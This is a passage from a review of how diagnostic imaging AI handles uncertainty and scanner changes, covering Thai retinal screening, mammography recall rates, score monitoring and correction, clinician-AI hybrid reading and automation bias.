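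Local labels also help in choosing the uncertainty score. Band and colleagues would have picked the wrong method if they had relied on American images, and the best score differed between New York and Barcelona. A few hundred labelled local cases would at least reveal a failure as large as the one on the tissue transformer. They would give only a rough estimate of the error rate among the model's most confident predictions, because the model gets few of those cases wrong.

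The evidence on this point is weaker for the diffusion classifiers than for the methods above. LaDiNE was tested on artificially damaged images and the reconstruction method on familiar collections, so neither set of tests measured whether disagreement among candidates rises at a new hospital. The retinal and tissue results are a reason for caution, because scores that worked well on familiar images were often much less useful on unfamiliar ones.

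*RadLE 2.0* (July 2026) tests the confidence of general-purpose AI models but not the effect of a change of scanner. On its 200 cases, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758. A model's score on such a test could change if the same patients were imaged on another scanner.

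## What has been observed in systems in clinical use

Once a hospital installs a diagnostic model, the model has to work with whatever images the staff take, and its results affect patients' care. Researchers have seldom observed models directly under these conditions. More often they run a model in *silent mode*, where it processes current patients' images but clinicians don't see its output, or they run a marketed product on a clinic's stored images. Hospitals could supply much of the missing evidence, but few products come with a plan for collecting it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after installation.

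### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists to check them for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Nurses in clinics therefore photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when Google installed a deep learning system in 11 of these clinics. They visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview nurses.

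Before the system arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches and usually waited one to two weeks for an answer. Most nurses could recognise an abnormal retina but could not judge how severe the damage was. Beede and colleagues report that nurses hoped to learn from the system and to use its results to support their readings when doctors dismissed them.

Google's medical AI was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could return a result in less than ten minutes. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones. In the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Staff told these patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day,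 which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and they were frustrated at sending away patients in whom they saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delay. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

Rejecting poor images is a form of selective prediction, with image quality as the score. It protects accuracy on the remaining images, but the harm to the other patients depends on who reads their images and how soon. If a system rejects the photographs of 20 out of 100 patients and is right about 90% of the rest, 72 patients get a correct answer, 8 get a wrong one, and the 20 who get no answer are left out of the accuracy figure.

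Interviews and observation revealed these burdens, which no test on stored photographs would have shown. They could not establish whether the nurses were right about the rejected patients, because a specialist would have had to assess each one. Google's team responded by working with local staff on new procedures, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later trial of the system on patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reread the images, and specificity was about 95% for both. This is good evidence that the system can work in ordinary clinics. But the trial admitted only patients with at least one eye that staff could photograph, so it provides little evidence of the system's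 accuracy on the hardest cases. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists several expected benefits as open questions, including whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend a referral.

### Recall rates that moved with the scanner

In breast screening, a woman is *recalled* for further tests when her mammogram looks suspicious. A model scores each mammogram and recommends recall if the score is above a fixed threshold. If a new mammography machine raises or lowers the scores, the recall rate can change even when the women screened are no different.

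Researchers ran Mia, a commercial system that scores mammograms from 0 to 1, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened by the service in Grampian, Scotland, between 2016 and 2019. At the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. The vendor had trained it partly on images from Hologic machines, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model used in Grampian.

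The vendor then used local cases with known outcomes to choose a new threshold, and a second problem appeared. Although Mia had not changed, its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on machines with one version of Hologic's software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on machines with the next version. Separate thresholds for the two versions reduced the overall recall rate to 13.0%, with a sensitivity of 91.4% for cancers found at screening. The first human reader had recalled 5.4% of the same women and found 86.1% of those cancers.

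The evidence that the update caused the jump in Mia's recall rate is unusually strong for observational data. Four machines received the update at different times, and Mia's recall rate jumped on each one when that machine was updated, while the human readers' recall rate showed no similar jump. For a change in the population to explain this, it would have had to reach each machine's patients on the date of that machine's update.

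More recently, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently during live screening at 12 London sites for about two months from late 2023. They had set a threshold for each of the two screening services using older images, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC was still 0.98, as in the older data.

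The researchers raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate at most two percentage points above the first reader's. One service just met this target (6.7% against 4.7%), but the other did not (10% against 4.7%). In the older images, the recall rate had already been higher on a newer Hologic model (10.9%) than on its predecessor (6.3%). New machines are a likely cause of the higher recall rates, but human readers had also become more selective since 2016 and the mix of patients had changed. Researchers cannot separate these causes with the London data the way they could in Grampian, where the updates were staggered.

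Differences between manufacturers can be just as large. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a marketed product that scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 stored Swiss mammograms. The table compares one score threshold for all machines with a separate threshold for each.

| Machine | Flagged, threshold 23 | Sensitivity, threshold 23 | Own threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold |
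|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With the shared threshold, the product missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found at screening on the Philips machine. A lower threshold recovered only some of them. According to an executive at the vendor, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the poor result. Blum and colleagues suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for use with the product at all. The separate thresholds may perform worse in practice than they did here, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same mammograms.

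### How a hospital can notice a shift

Monitoring begins with a reference period during which the model performs acceptably. The hospital records the model's scores from that period, along with the imaging machine, its software version and the main settings used for each image. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that does much of this automatically. It first runs each new model silently, then logs every input and output. Clinicians can also correct the model's answer, give a reason for doubting it or mark an image as poor.

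The next step is to compare new scores with the reference scores, separately for each machine. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. Scores average 20 for healthy women and 45 for women with cancer, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. With a threshold of 37, the programme recalls 505 women (5%), including 63 with cancer. A scanner update then raises scores by an average of 3.5 points, but the increase varies between images, with a standard deviation of 2.

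The same threshold now recalls 990 women (10%). The extra recalls include 7 women with cancer and 478 healthy women. The AUROC falls only from 0.961 to 0.958 because most women keep roughly the same place in the ranking, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would see almost no sign of a problem.

A service can detect the problem quickly from its recall rate. One that screens 250 women a week expects 12 or 13 recalls, and chance alone will rarely produce more than 22. After the update, recalls average about 25 a week, so the count would probably exceed 22 in the first week. By the same standard, a smaller rise in the recall rate, from 5% to 6%, would take about four months to detect.

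Comparing all the scores is more sensitive than counting those above the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. In the example D is about 0.14. With 1,000 reference scores and 250 new ones, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.10 one time in 20. A hospital that tests every week at this level should therefore expect two or three false alarms a year.

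Scores can also stay much the same when the images change, as in the 2024 mammography tests by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, so a hospital can also track features that a network extracts from the images, or simple properties such as brightness and sharpness. For mammograms, *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines seven acquisition parameters that a hospital could track, including machine version, X-ray exposure, compression force and breast thickness. In Grampian, researchers used the software version recorded in the image files to trace the jump in recalls.

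The share of rejected or uncertain cases is worth charting separately, preferably for each site and operator. In Thailand, such a chart might have pointed to the rooms with poor lighting. An eye specialist commenting to MDedge on a later American programme said that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training to avoid unusable pictures, and called the problem fixable. But a steady share of uncertain cases is only weak evidence that a system is still working well, because networks can be confidently wrong on images from a new source.

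### Checking a labelled sample

Dolin and colleagues treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses, each needing its own statistical test. Only the test for a loss of performance requires diagnoses, so after an alarm a hospital has to establish the correct diagnosis for a sample of cases.

Experts can check recalled patients fairly easily because many of them have further tests anyway, but missed disease is harder to measure. In the example, the threshold before the update misses 17 cancers among the 9,495 women who are not recalled, or about 0.18%. If experts reread 500 randomly chosen mammograms from this group and found no cancer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, more than three times the original rate. It is more efficient to check how the model scored cancers that human readers found on the new machine, as Blum and colleagues did, but this leaves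 out cancers that both the readers and the model missed.

Some cancers are found only long after screening. Kelly and colleagues followed women for up to 39 months for the older images, but in the live test they could count only cancers found soon after screening. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each patient group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That number of examinations may be too low, because their live test found 73 cancers in 9,266 examinations. At that rate, finding 150 to 200 cancers would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

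Even a confirmed loss of performance can have several possible causes. *The silent trial* (2022) reports a sharp drop in performance when a model for detecting obstructed kidneys on children's ultrasound scans was tested on new patients. These patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the image processing had changed. Adding age and side to the model improved its AUROC only slightly. This suggests that age and side do not fully explain the drop, but it does not prove that the change in image processing does.

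### Correcting scores without new labels

If an update has shifted the scores but hardly changed the ranking, a hospital may be able to correct them before any new diagnoses are available. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, call their method unsupervised prediction alignment. It computes the cumulative distributions of the reference scores and of recent scores from the changed machine, fits a curve that matches one to the other, and applies the curve to each new score s:

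s' = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

In the breast screening example, the update raises the score that 5% of women exceed from 37 to just under 41. The method converts a score just under 41 back to 37, so the old threshold again recalls about 5% of women. The ranking of women imaged on that machine doesn't change, so the AUROC for them stays the same.

The researchers tested the alignment method on stored mammograms from three makes of scanner absent from their model's training data. On the IMS Giotto scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose from 0.295 to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE scanners, the index hardly changed, but the method restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 examinations from a new scanner were enough for good results. They also simulated a software update by sharpening images, and alignment based on the previous two weeks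 of examinations soon restored the balance.

In one comparison, alignment also lowered the expected calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14. This nearly restored the calibration seen on the reference scanner, which was still imperfect, with an error of 0.13.

The main risk of alignment is that it can hide a real increase in cancer. The method relies on the disease being as common as before, so if scores rise because more women have cancer, it pushes them back down. Choosing a threshold to hit a target recall rate, as Kelly and colleagues did, carries a similar risk. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that someone can look for other causes. They also say that alignment does not replace regular audits. Alignment would not have solved the problem on the Swiss Philips machine, where sensitivity was well below the radiologists'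 94.3% even with a separate threshold. Some of Roschewitz's team worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, the maker of Mia. The team's evidence comes from simulations on stored images, not from a hospital that relied on the corrected scores.

### What marketed products report about uncertainty

ProFound AI gives each examination a case score that users might read as a measure of uncertainty. Blum and colleagues describe this score as the algorithm's certainty that a mammogram contains cancer, relative to an internal database. That is closer to a confidence than to a separate estimate of how far to trust the answer. Mia's score is broadly similar, while Google's mammography system gives a recall decision and marks suspicious areas. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that Google's model is not perfectly calibrated as a probability of disease. The published descriptions of these three systems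 mention no separate uncertainty score for each image, so there is no clinical record of how well such a score would detect their errors.

The Swiss figures show how much the meaning of a case score can depend on the machine. Among women who scored 23 or more, about 2.4% of those examined on a Siemens machine had cancer, compared with 1.6% on GE and 8% on Philips. The median score for cancers found at screening was 75 on Siemens and 28 on Philips. A radiologist used to Siemens images might find a score of 28 mildly reassuring, although half of these cancers on the Philips machine scored no higher. The radiologists had read these mammograms without AI, so the study could not test how often such a score would mislead them.

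## Experiments in which clinicians work with uncertainty information

Even when an uncertainty score identifies a model's errors, the benefit to patients depends on how clinicians use it. Researchers have studied this in two ways. In a replay, they take past cases with known outcomes, apply a rule that assigns each decision to the model or the clinicians, and count the results. In a reader study, clinicians interpret images with and without the uncertainty information. Most of these studies use mammograms.

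### Letting a model decide only when its uncertainty is low

Two radiologists read every mammogram in the Dutch screening programme. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht to test letting a model make some of the recall decisions, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. The model gave each examination a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty was low, the model alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise the radiologists' decision stood. The team chose the cut-offs using data from half of the women and tested the rule on the other half.

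The model's result was final for 38% of the examinations, which reduced the radiologists' reading to 61.9% of its usual amount. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, against 23.9 with double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, against 6.7. (The 332 screen-detected cancers in the whole collection work out to 8.0 per 1,000, and the release contains no explanation for the difference.) The model's AUROC was 0.96 on examinations with low uncertainty and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertainty score separated easier cases from harder ones.

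The rule also caught some of the model's errors. Under the model alone, two women with invasive cancer would not have been recalled, but their uncertainty scores were 0.86 and 0.98, so the radiologists' decision to recall them stood. The rule missed one early cancer that screening had found in a 52-year-old woman, whose score was 0.57. The first of her two radiologists had also read her mammogram as normal.

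The score was the entropy of the average cancer probability in the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no outcome, this ranks cases in the same order as plain confidence, so the rule works much like two cut-offs on a risk score, with radiologists reading the cases in between. Simple triage by risk can save even more reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a replay of 30,724 Norwegian examinations in which a commercial risk score could cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The two replays used different models and women, so they don't show which rule is better.

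In the Dutch replay, the model alone made 19% of the recall decisions. Verboom suggests that radiologists could review these too. That would add only four or five examinations per 1,000 to their workload.

### Passing on only the cases that clinicians read better

High uncertainty is a good reason to pass a case to a clinician only if the clinician is more likely to get it right. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built this comparison into CoDoC, a Google system that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. CoDoC is a small add-on to an existing diagnostic model. It learns from past cases, each with the model's score z, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates the advantage of passing the case on:

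A(z) = λ · p(z|sick) · [c₁(z) − m₁(z)] + (1 − λ) · p(z|healthy) · [c₀(z) − m₀(z)]

Here c₁ is the share of sick patients with score z whom clinicians call sick, and c₀ is the share of healthy patients with that score whom they call healthy. The model's shares, m₁ and m₀, are always 0 or 1 because the score determines its decision. The constant λ sets the weight of sensitivity relative to specificity. A clinician gets the case if A(z) is above zero.

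Suppose the model would recall every woman in a narrow band of scores that contains 10% of all women with cancer and 2% of all healthy women. In this band, clinicians recall 85% of the women with cancer and clear 90% of the healthy ones. With λ at 0.5, the clinicians' advantage over the model is 0.5 × 0.10 × (0.85 − 1) + 0.5 × 0.02 × (0.90 − 0), or 0.0015, so the clinicians decide these cases. If they recalled only 80% of the women with cancer, their advantage would be −0.001 and the model would decide.

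The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
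| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The specificity-tuned version with double reading is the most convincing. It did slightly better than double reading on both measures and cut human reads from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

The other two versions involve trade-offs that Dvijotham and colleagues play down. Tuning for sensitivity would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading, but also raised about 250 more false alarms. They count the specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a loss of up to five percentage points, which would be over 1,200 extra false alarms in this group. CoDoC with a single reader had 0.4 points higher specificity than double reading but 3.2 points lower sensitivity, or about 13 more missed cancers, yet they describe it as more accurate.

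Passing cases to radiologists did not always help. The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the products but did not improve the two most accurate. To check whether a better rule might have helped these two, the researchers fitted CoDoC to the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores, but there was still almost no improvement. The radiologists were no better than these two products in any range of scores, so the products' confidence could not be used to decide when to consult a radiologist.

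CoDoC also worked in a new population after it was retuned on local data. The model tested in England was less accurate on mammograms from a US community screening centre. The researchers retuned CoDoC on 8,783 examinations from that centre, 139 of them with cancer. Its specificity was then 3.2 percentage points higher than that of the centre's radiologists, with fewer than half the reads. Many hospitals would find it hard to collect that many cancer cases.

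### What a replay assumes

The radiologists in these replays made their decisions while reading every examination, so the results hold only if they would decide the same way when reading just the cases that the model passes on. They might recall more women if they knew that the model's output was uncertain, and a long run of difficult images could tire them. They might also have more time for each image because they would have fewer to read.

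A common worry is that readers may behave differently when cancer becomes more or less common among the images they see. This applies less to the Dutch study, where the cancer rate was similar in the uncertain cases (8.6 per 1,000) and the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). The savings are less likely to carry over to other countries. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, that the numbers would differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

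In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) combined a reader study with a replay and used the radiologist's uncertainty instead of the model's. Four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience each read 300 examinations, a fifth of them with cancer. They gave an opinion, saw the model's marks and risk score, and could then revise their opinion. They could also leave a case as uncertain.

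Seeing the model's output changed little. Sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 59.0%, and specificity fell from 83.6% to 82.4%. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the model had decided the cases that the radiologists left uncertain. Sensitivity would have been 70.5% and specificity 91.1%. (The abstract credits the 91.1% to a different rule, which had a specificity of 81.5% in the results table.)

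Much of this gain depends on how one counts the uncertain answers. Under the paper's other counting method, the unaided radiologists already had a sensitivity of 67.3%, and the improvement to 70.5% was not statistically significant. Specificity still rose, from 87.3% to 91.1%. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would use the "uncertain" label just as often if they knew that the model would then make the decision.

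### A reader study with three zones

The most direct test of an uncertainty display comes from Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do, who presented it at RSNA's 2026 meeting. Their system puts each mammogram in one of three zones. "Rule-in" means that a positive AI result is reliable, "rule-out" means that a negative one is, and "uncertain" tells radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these averages:

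| Reading condition | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The article's summary line gives the last sensitivity as 93%. Specificity, positive predictive value and overall AUROC did not differ significantly between the conditions.

The negative predictive value is the share of patients with a negative reading who really are free of cancer. It depends on π, the share of patients in the test who have cancer:

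NPV = spec × (1 − π) / [spec × (1 − π) + (1 − sens) × π]

With a sensitivity of 61.7%, a negative predictive value of 66.4% means that about 51% of the cases were cancers if specificity was 80%, or about 40% if it was 50%, compared with about 1% in the Dutch programme. Researchers often include a high proportion of cancers in a test because readers would otherwise need to read thousands of images to see enough of them, but the resulting predictive values don't apply to screening.

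If half the cases were cancers, the other figures imply specificities of about 76% unassisted, 66% with standard AI and 88% with the zones. If the unassisted and three-zone results held in a screening programme with 7 cancers per 1,000 women, the NPV would be 99.65% unassisted and 99.96% with the zones, a gain of 0.3 points instead of 28. The gain would still matter, because missed cancers would fall from 27 to about 4 per 10,000 women.

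The effect may not be this large. Specificity differences of 12 to 22 points would be important if real, so their lack of statistical significance suggests a small study. It is also hard to see how sensitivity could rise by 33 points, with no loss of specificity, while the AUROC stayed about the same. Bahl called for larger reader studies and for validation in varied screening populations, and the result is promising enough to justify them.

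### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and overlook evidence against it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected less experienced radiologists to be affected but was surprised that the most experienced were too.

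More recent experiments also found a strong effect. Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers that the tool missed. On 14 healthy cases with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The tool gives each mark a score, and low scores may have helped readers dismiss the false marks. Missed cancers had no mark or score, and readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that no cancer was there.

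Eye tracking offered only a weak possible explanation, because the difference in gaze time was very small. AuntMinnie reports that readers' gaze rested for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56 on cases with missed cancers, while a conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), gives the same two figures for cases with false alarms.

Asking radiologists to form their own opinion first is a common proposal for reducing the bias, but the evidence for it is mixed. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six radiologists 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the false advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct opinion to a wrong one in 33.9%. The difference is small, given that forming an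 opinion first would add a step to every reading. A study in *Nature Medicine* is more encouraging. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* says that clinicians in that study relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own assessment.

### Numbers, heatmaps, words and sets

A probability is the simplest way to show uncertainty. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images in each of five conditions, in a fixed order. They started unaided, then saw an AI model's diagnosis, then its probabilities, and finally two versions that also marked the tumour's location. The model was right about 80%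 of the time.

When the model's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw a diagnosis without probabilities. This is how one would want them to react. The abstract adds that high confidence greatly increased trust and caused overreliance, which lowered accuracy. The results don't support this well. The increase in trust was not significant (p = 0.169), and the p-values for accuracy look like a misprint:

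| Confidence shown | Change in accuracy | Stated p-value | Implied standard error | Implied standard error if the p-values are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | −1.5 points | 0.020 | 0.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Low | −8.7 points | 0.675 | 21 points | 3.7 points |

Two groups of images in the same experiment should have broadly similar standard errors, and they do if the p-values are swapped. If the p-values were swapped, the significant fall in accuracy was on low-confidence images, which may have been harder, and there is no sign that high confidence did harm. The fixed order of the conditions is also a problem, because practice and fatigue could have affected the later ones.

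In an earlier experiment, reported in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, accuracy on suspicious breast findings rose by a modest 2.8% when radiologists saw both the algorithm's certainty and a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced its answer. The heatmap alone did not help. The algorithm's certainty was the main influence on whether radiologists changed their diagnosis, so a wrong certainty level could probably mislead them just as easily.

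Heatmaps did much better in Pesapane's experiment, where they cut the share of false recommendations that radiologists followed from 36.1% to 17.8%. But all six radiologists used the heatmaps in their last session, after two earlier rounds with the same images. The false recommendations were also artificial. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they may have contradicted the false advice more than heatmaps for genuine errors would. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, an earlier pilot study, found no significant benefit from explanations. Its participants often looked at heatmaps but rarely used the numerical information.

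Written explanations carry a different risk because fluent text can sound certain regardless of the model's probability. In the *Nature Medicine* study, explanations from a language model raised clinicians' confidence even when the model was wrong, and clinicians did best when they saw only its prediction. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a similar result in chest imaging from Jiyoung Song and colleagues. Readers tended to decide correctly when the model's confidence was high, but good rationales also led them to accept wrong suggestions, though expertise seemed to offer some protection.

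Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a number. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that people have no single best way to use such a set, and that its effect on decisions compared with other formats is still unclear. Suppose a dermatologist would take a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 10%. The set {melanoma, benign mole} is consistent with either a 15% or a 60% chance of melanoma, and the chance may exceed 10% even if the set omits melanoma. With a calibrated probability, the dermatologist could apply the 10% threshold directly. The set may still remind the dermatologist to consider an overlooked diagnosis.

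Clinicians may learn from experience how far to trust a display of uncertainty, but only if they find out which patients had the disease. *Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to show the uncertainty in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where the outcome may not be known for years. Clinicians who read such forecasts have little chance to notice if the stated uncertainty is wrong.

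### When the displayed uncertainty is wrong

The automation-bias experiments gave clinicians wrong advice. None kept the advice fixed and falsified only the uncertainty shown with it, so the effect of a wrong uncertainty label has to be estimated.

Chen's results allow a rough estimate of how many cancers wrong labels would cause readers to miss. Suppose a system wrongly labels 5 out of 100 cancers "reliably negative", and the label affects readers as much as a missing mark did. Readers would find 39% of these 5 cancers instead of 71%, so they would miss one or two more. If a new scanner raised the number of wrong labels to 30, they would miss about ten more. The loss would be greater under a rule like Verboom's, where no radiologist reads a case with low uncertainty. All 30 cancers would be missed, including about 21 that a radiologist would have found.

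Overstating uncertainty does less harm than understating it. Under Verboom's rule, an examination with a needlessly high uncertainty score goes to two radiologists, as it would have without the model, so the model saves no reading time. With a display like the three zones, the reader loses the model's help on that case. A hospital that has just changed its scanner could therefore limit the risk by sending every case to radiologists until it has checked the scores on local images.

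## What clinicians, professional bodies and regulators ask for

Radiologists want a model tested on their own patients and want to know how far to trust each finding. Professional guidance covers robustness and calibration in more detail but sets no minimum score. US and EU rules leave most of the specifics to manufacturers, so a hospital that buys a model still has to decide what evidence it needs.

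### What radiologists want to know

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 Thai radiologists and 10 AI experts about software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists had practised for 5 to 33 years, and all used such software daily. They considered a heatmap of suspicious areas and a confidence level for each finding the two most essential features.

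These radiologists wanted a form of uncertainty information, but the interviewers had raised the subject. They asked about heatmaps, confidence information and tools for reporting errors, and the study did not count how many radiologists wanted each one. One radiologist was mainly interested in the heatmap and cared only a little about the confidence level.

The radiologists also wanted to know how the software calculates its confidence, how sensitive and specific it is, and which findings it handles badly. One participant suggested hiding findings that depend on the patient's history, such as tuberculosis, or marking them as uncertain. A confidence score computed from the image alone may not flag these findings. An old scar can look much like active tuberculosis, and the model may give it a high score because it lacks the history that would raise doubt.

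The AI experts proposed coloured warnings for low-confidence findings. One of them cautioned that high confidence does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place.

Most participants thought doctors more often trust AI too little than too much. This impression may not be reliable, because a doctor who wrongly accepts the software's answer may never find out. In the experiments on automation bias, even very experienced readers often followed wrong advice.

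Several radiologists had learned from daily use where the software tends to go wrong, and they rechecked those findings. This is a sensible form of local calibration, but it works only while the software's weak points stay the same. A new X-ray detector or model version could change them without anyone telling the radiologists.

Radiologists in a Singapore survey were most confident in AI systems that had been tested on local data. Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, surveyed 17 radiologists who had each read at least 500 mammograms with AI. They rated their confidence in a system at 9.3 out of 10 if it had been tested on local data, 8.8 if its use followed national screening guidelines and 5.8 if the evidence was the vendor's own analysis.

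The sample was only 17 radiologists from one department, 13 of them still in training. But the 3.5-point gap between the ratings for local and vendor evidence is more than four times its approximate standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologists were rating sources of evidence, so the results don't show how much they would value an uncertainty score.

Only seven of the 17 agreed that AI reduced their workload. In separate interviews with ten radiologists, one said they felt obliged to investigate when AI flagged a mammogram that had looked normal. An uncertainty label could relieve some of that pressure by showing which findings are weak, or add to it by giving radiologists another thing to investigate.

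Both studies asked radiologists who already used AI. Pathologists, dermatologists and eye specialists work with different images and may have other priorities. For example, an eye clinic that depends on photographs taken by nurses may care more about what happens to rejected images than about a confidence level.

### What professional guidance covers

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, sets out what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. It covers calibration, as one measure of performance, and results for important subgroups. It sets no minimum performance, so a paper can satisfy every item while describing a badly calibrated model.

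FUTURE-AI, a 2025 international consensus guideline, also covers how to build and test a model. Robustness is one of its six principles. The guideline recommends that developers list the likely sources of variation in the data, including differences in equipment. They should then train the model on data that represent this variation and test it against the same variation. The guideline also recommends checking that a model works at the site where clinicians will use it.

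Radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement in 2024 on developing, buying and monitoring AI tools. It suggests how departments can check that a tool stays stable and safe in use.

In their review of Alzheimer's MRI models, Chen and colleagues give more specific advice on uncertainty scores. They recommend a calibration curve, a measure such as the Brier score, error rates at different levels of abstention, and tests on unfamiliar images. They also advise researchers to recheck the scores on outside data and not to assume that one threshold suits every site.

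The Alzheimer's disease review also recommends that papers give software versions and explain what happened to scans that failed processing. The explanation matters because an accuracy figure may leave out these scans, as with the rejected eye photographs in Thailand. Both recommendations would apply equally well to a chest X-ray model.

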